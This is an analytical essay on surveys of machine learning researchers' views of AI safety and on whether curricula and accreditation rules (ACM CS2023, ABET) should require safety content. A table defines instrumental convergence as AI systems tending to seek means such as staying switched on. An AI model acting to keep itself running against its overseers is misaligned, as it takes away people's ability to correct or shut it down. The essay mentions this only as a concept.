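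Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have thought both that these risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Like the ESPAI answers on alignment, this suggests that many researchers take the subject seriously but don't find it urgent.

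Their knowledge of it was patchy. Field counted people as unfamiliar with a concept if they had never heard of it or had only heard of it:

| Concept | What it means | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI pursue what people actually want | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people can't fully check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different final goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
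| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |

If 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, so the claim in Field's abstract that only 21% had heard of it can't be right.

The last row of the table suggests that researchers can be unfamiliar with a term but still understand the idea. Empirical risk minimization is a basic idea in machine learning, and many of the 43% have probably used it without knowing its name. Some researchers may likewise understand the problem of supervising a very capable system without knowing the term "scalable oversight". But the gap was much wider among academics, of whom 26% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization and 70% with instrumental convergence.

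Almost all the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 claimed some familiarity with AI safety research, but people can more easily claim knowledge of a broad field than of a particular concept.

An answer of "more" is harder to interpret when it comes from a researcher who doesn't know the field's main ideas, because that researcher probably doesn't know how many people work on them. They may underestimate how much research exists, or not realise how much remains to be done.

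Field also found that the participants least concerned about catastrophic risks tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggested that better explanations of those concepts could help. But the survey can't show that learning about safety makes researchers more concerned, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

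## What the results imply about requiring safety in machine learning courses

Since 70% of ESPAI respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more, one might expect most machine learning faculty to favour required safety content, meaning material on AI safety that every student in a course or degree must study. Faculty here means university staff who teach courses and vote on curricula. AI Impacts did not ask about teaching, and no other published survey appears to have put this question to faculty. To get from the 70% to a faculty majority, one has to assume that:

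- faculty share the views of AI researchers in general
- people who want more from "society" also want it from their own department
- people who want more safety research want all students to learn about safety
- they would still want this if they had to cut something else from the course

The survey results provide a reasonable case for requiring safety in machine learning courses. A large majority of researchers wanted safety to have more priority, and the share was similar in 2019, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' definition of safety research also includes topics that fit easily into a machine learning course. For example, a lecturer who already teaches students to evaluate a classifier could add a class on interpreting its decisions, without covering the risk of human extinction. Safety research also needs more trained researchers if it is to grow.

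The case against a requirement is that respondents endorsed a general goal without having to give anything up, whereas a requirement would take hours from particular courses and oblige particular people to teach the new material. Someone who wants twice as many people working on safety may also see no reason for every student to study it, since an elective could train the extra researchers.

### How many respondents are faculty

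Suppose a share p of respondents support prioritizing safety research and a share f of respondents are faculty. Faculty support is lowest if everyone else is a supporter. Those other people make up 1 − f of the sample, so the share of faculty in support is at least (p − (1 − f)) / f, or zero if that is negative. With p = 0.70, this gives:

| Faculty as a share of respondents | Minimum support among faculty |
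|---|---|
| 75% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |

The 70% is therefore guaranteed to include most faculty only if faculty make up more than 60% of respondents. If they make up 30% or less, it could include no faculty at all.

Faculty probably made up well under 60% of respondents. Grace and colleagues report that respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, about the length of a doctorate. In the 2019 survey, a third of respondents were doctoral students. If the same share of ESPAI's 2023 respondents were doctoral students, and about a fifth worked in industry, no more than about 47% were faculty. That 47% includes postdoctoral researchers and other staff who don't vote on curricula. The guaranteed minimum would then be 36% or lower.

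These minimums assume that every student and every engineer wants more safety research, which is very unlikely. If faculty make up a quarter of respondents and their support is 20 points lower than everyone else's, 55% of faculty still favour more safety research. The gap would have to reach about 27 points for faculty support to fall to 50%.

The published breakdowns by job and seniority cover only forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence of whether faculty support safety research. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in academia and industry gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction. In figures from AI Impacts, the share who saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome was 10 percentage points lower among people with twenty or more years in their field than among all respondents. If support for safety research fell by as much, about 60% of the most experienced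 group would still be in favour. But support may not fall along with concern, and years in a field are only a rough guide to who is faculty.

A bigger problem is that the sample left out many of the people who would vote. Many people who teach machine learning, especially at teaching-focused colleges, publish outside the six venues or not at all. If a whole computer science department votes on its degree requirements, the voters also include specialists in databases, graphics and theory, most of whom AI Impacts would have had no reason to contact.

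### From research to teaching

A subject can deserve more research because nobody has good answers yet, which also makes it harder to teach. A professor might support a large increase in funding for alignment research and still think undergraduates are better off learning statistics, which will be just as valid in ten years.

Support for required safety content could also, in principle, be higher than 70%. Among ESPAI respondents, 22% thought safety research had about the right priority, and some of them may still believe that every student should learn its findings.

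However, a curriculum committee has to compare safety with other topics, and only 31% of ESPAI respondents rated the alignment problem as more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. That question is also about research rather than teaching, but it is closer to the committee's choice than a question about whether society should prioritize AI safety research more.

### What computing instructors say about teaching ethics

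The closest evidence on teaching concerns ethics, which overlaps with safety on topics such as bias. Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, surveyed 138 people who taught computing in higher education, 92% of them in the United States. Of the respondents, 93% agreed that students benefit from discussing ethics in computing classes, and 76% said ethics does not get in the way of learning core topics.

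Each instructor also answered questions about one course they had taught. Seventy-six had included ethics in that course and 42 had not. Only about 10 of the 138 instructors did not agree that students gain value from discussing ethics, so at least 32 of the 42 who left ethics out agreed that students gain from discussing it.

Asked why they didn't include ethics, some instructors said they had too much technical material to cover, or that ethics belonged in another course. Others said they had no control over the curriculum. One said they might have to "remove a topic or two" to make room. In the whole sample, 68% agreed that including ethics takes a substantial amount of an instructor's time.

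A lecturer who leaves ethics out of an algorithms course may still support requiring students to study it elsewhere in the degree. Instructors may also be more willing to include ethics in machine learning courses than in most others. One instructor who had left it out of an algorithms course told Smith and colleagues that they would certainly have included it in a machine learning course, where they thought the connection was obvious.

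Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, surveyed 318 computing educators in the United States between December 2022 and April 2023. They asked how departments should teach ethics:

| Preferred approach | Share |
|---|---|
| A standalone course and ethics within other courses | 57% |
| Only within other technical courses | 25% |
| Only a standalone course | 14% |

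About seven in ten wanted a standalone course, and most of those also wanted ethics taught in other courses, a combination that takes the most teaching time. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make safety compulsory, but the question did not specify whether the course would be required or what the department would drop to make room for it.

Barkhuff and colleagues also asked educators who did not teach ethics to choose their reasons from a list. Of the roughly 46 who answered, 57% chose limited flexibility in course content, 46% said other courses should cover ethics, and 33% said they weren't familiar enough with it. Only one person said ethics was irrelevant to computing.

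Educators were less charitable about their colleagues' reasons. Among those who had taught ethics, 47% thought that others left it out because they considered it less important than technical content. Among those who had never taught it, 29% thought this of their colleagues. It's hard to tell who is right, partly because the explanations overlap. If a syllabus has no room for ethics, someone has decided that everything in it matters more.

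Both surveys probably overstate enthusiasm, because their recruitment messages mentioned ethics. The ESPAI invitation, by contrast, did not mention risk. In the survey by Barkhuff and colleagues, 82% of respondents had already taught some ethics.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to safety. Machine learning faculty may find interpretability or robustness easier to teach than moral philosophy, because these topics use methods they already know. But 67% of the instructors surveyed by Smith and colleagues felt confident about including ethics, whereas most academics in Field's survey were unfamiliar with at least one of scalable oversight and instrumental convergence. *Where are the Faculty* (Carraro et al., 2026) argues that universities already expect faculty to teach social and ethical skills with limited preparation and support. A safety requirement would probably make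 this problem worse unless departments also trained the instructors.

### Support for obligations on researchers

A 2019 survey provides some evidence of how researchers feel about rules that would bind them. Zhang and colleagues asked whether machine learning research institutions, including universities, should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethical implications of publishing a piece of work. A majority agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

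Researchers who wanted more priority for safety were more likely to support these reviews. This is some evidence for the inference, because it suggests that people who give the pro-safety answer are also more willing to accept new obligations. Still, 68% wanted more priority for safety while 59% supported review, and two thirds of that 59% agreed only "somewhat".

Support fell much further when the same researchers were asked what authors should have to share. While 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said this about the trained model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers wanted to encourage the sharing of code, training data and models but not to require it. Faculty could easily take the same view of safety courses and support offering one as long as it is optional.

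Answers about lethal autonomous weapons show a similar drop when people consider a personal sacrifice. Roughly three quarters of respondents opposed other researchers working on these weapons, but 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on them, and even that figure reflects only what people said they would do. Resigning is a far greater sacrifice than giving up two lectures, so the drop would probably be smaller for a course requirement.

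In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement of their work's impact with each paper, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them. So a major venue could introduce such a rule and enforce its ethical standards, at least in a few cases. But the rejections are little evidence of how much thought other authors put into their statements. Adding a new topic to a course also takes more continuing work than writing one statement per paper, because a lecturer must prepare the topic, teach it and mark students' work on it every year.

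### What guidelines and accreditation rules already require

Departments base their computer science degrees on guidelines that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish about once a decade. They wrote the latest version, CS2023, with AAAI. According to ACM, IEEE Computer Society, and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024), its task force kept the "CS Core", the topics that every graduate must know, to a minimum.

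In the chapter on AI, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the core consists of 12 hours of teaching, not counting hours shared with other subjects:

| Core topic | Hours |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 4 |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 |
| Fundamental issues | 2 |
| Search | 2 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 |

Under a broad definition of safety, the core already covers some safety topics, including bias in data and algorithms, fairness, explainability, privacy and human oversight of AI. But techniques for interpreting a model are "non-core", meaning optional, as is inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Neither the machine learning unit nor the core list on societal impact includes the alignment problem by name.

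Even two hours on alignment would be half as much time as the guidelines give to all of machine learning. Other topics are competing for the same hours. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records that when the task force asked AI researchers and educators to comment on a late draft, one complained that it looked "very archaic" because "just about everything is deep learning nowadays".

The guidelines are also only recommendations, and a degree can cover a topic without including it in the machine learning course. An older analysis of syllabi, We Count's *Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses*, found that computing programmes taught ethics but core technical machine learning courses did not often include it. CS2023 recommends teaching ethics alongside the technical methods rather than in a separate class, which would address this gap if departments followed the advice.

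Accreditation has more force because a programme must meet the criteria to get it. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) already require that graduates can make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles. Students must also study the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society.

ABET has been preparing additional criteria for bachelor's degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or similar terms in their titles. The draft published for comment in October 2025 listed "Ethics and responsible AI" among seven fundamental topics. The later version in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) changes this to "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". CSAB is the lead society for these criteria within ABET. The final vote was due on November 6, 2026. If approved, the criteria would take effect in fall 2027.

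This is probably the most realistic route to required safety content, and it does not depend on winning a vote in each department. Faculty would still decide what the requirement means in practice, because ABET's criteria list topics without prescribing courses and require that faculty have enough authority to shape the programme. One department could meet the new criterion with a full course on making AI systems secure and reliable, while another might try to meet it with a few lectures on data protection. Faculty opinion may therefore affect how much safety students study more than whether they have to study it.

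The new criteria would not apply to a machine learning course within an ordinary computer science degree. A separate proposal would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the required topics for all accredited computing degrees, and CSAB (2026) expects final action on it in fall 2027. But the proposal lists responsible use among the techniques, skills and tools that students need for computing practice. A department could probably satisfy the requirement by teaching students to use AI tools properly, without teaching them how to make an AI system safe.
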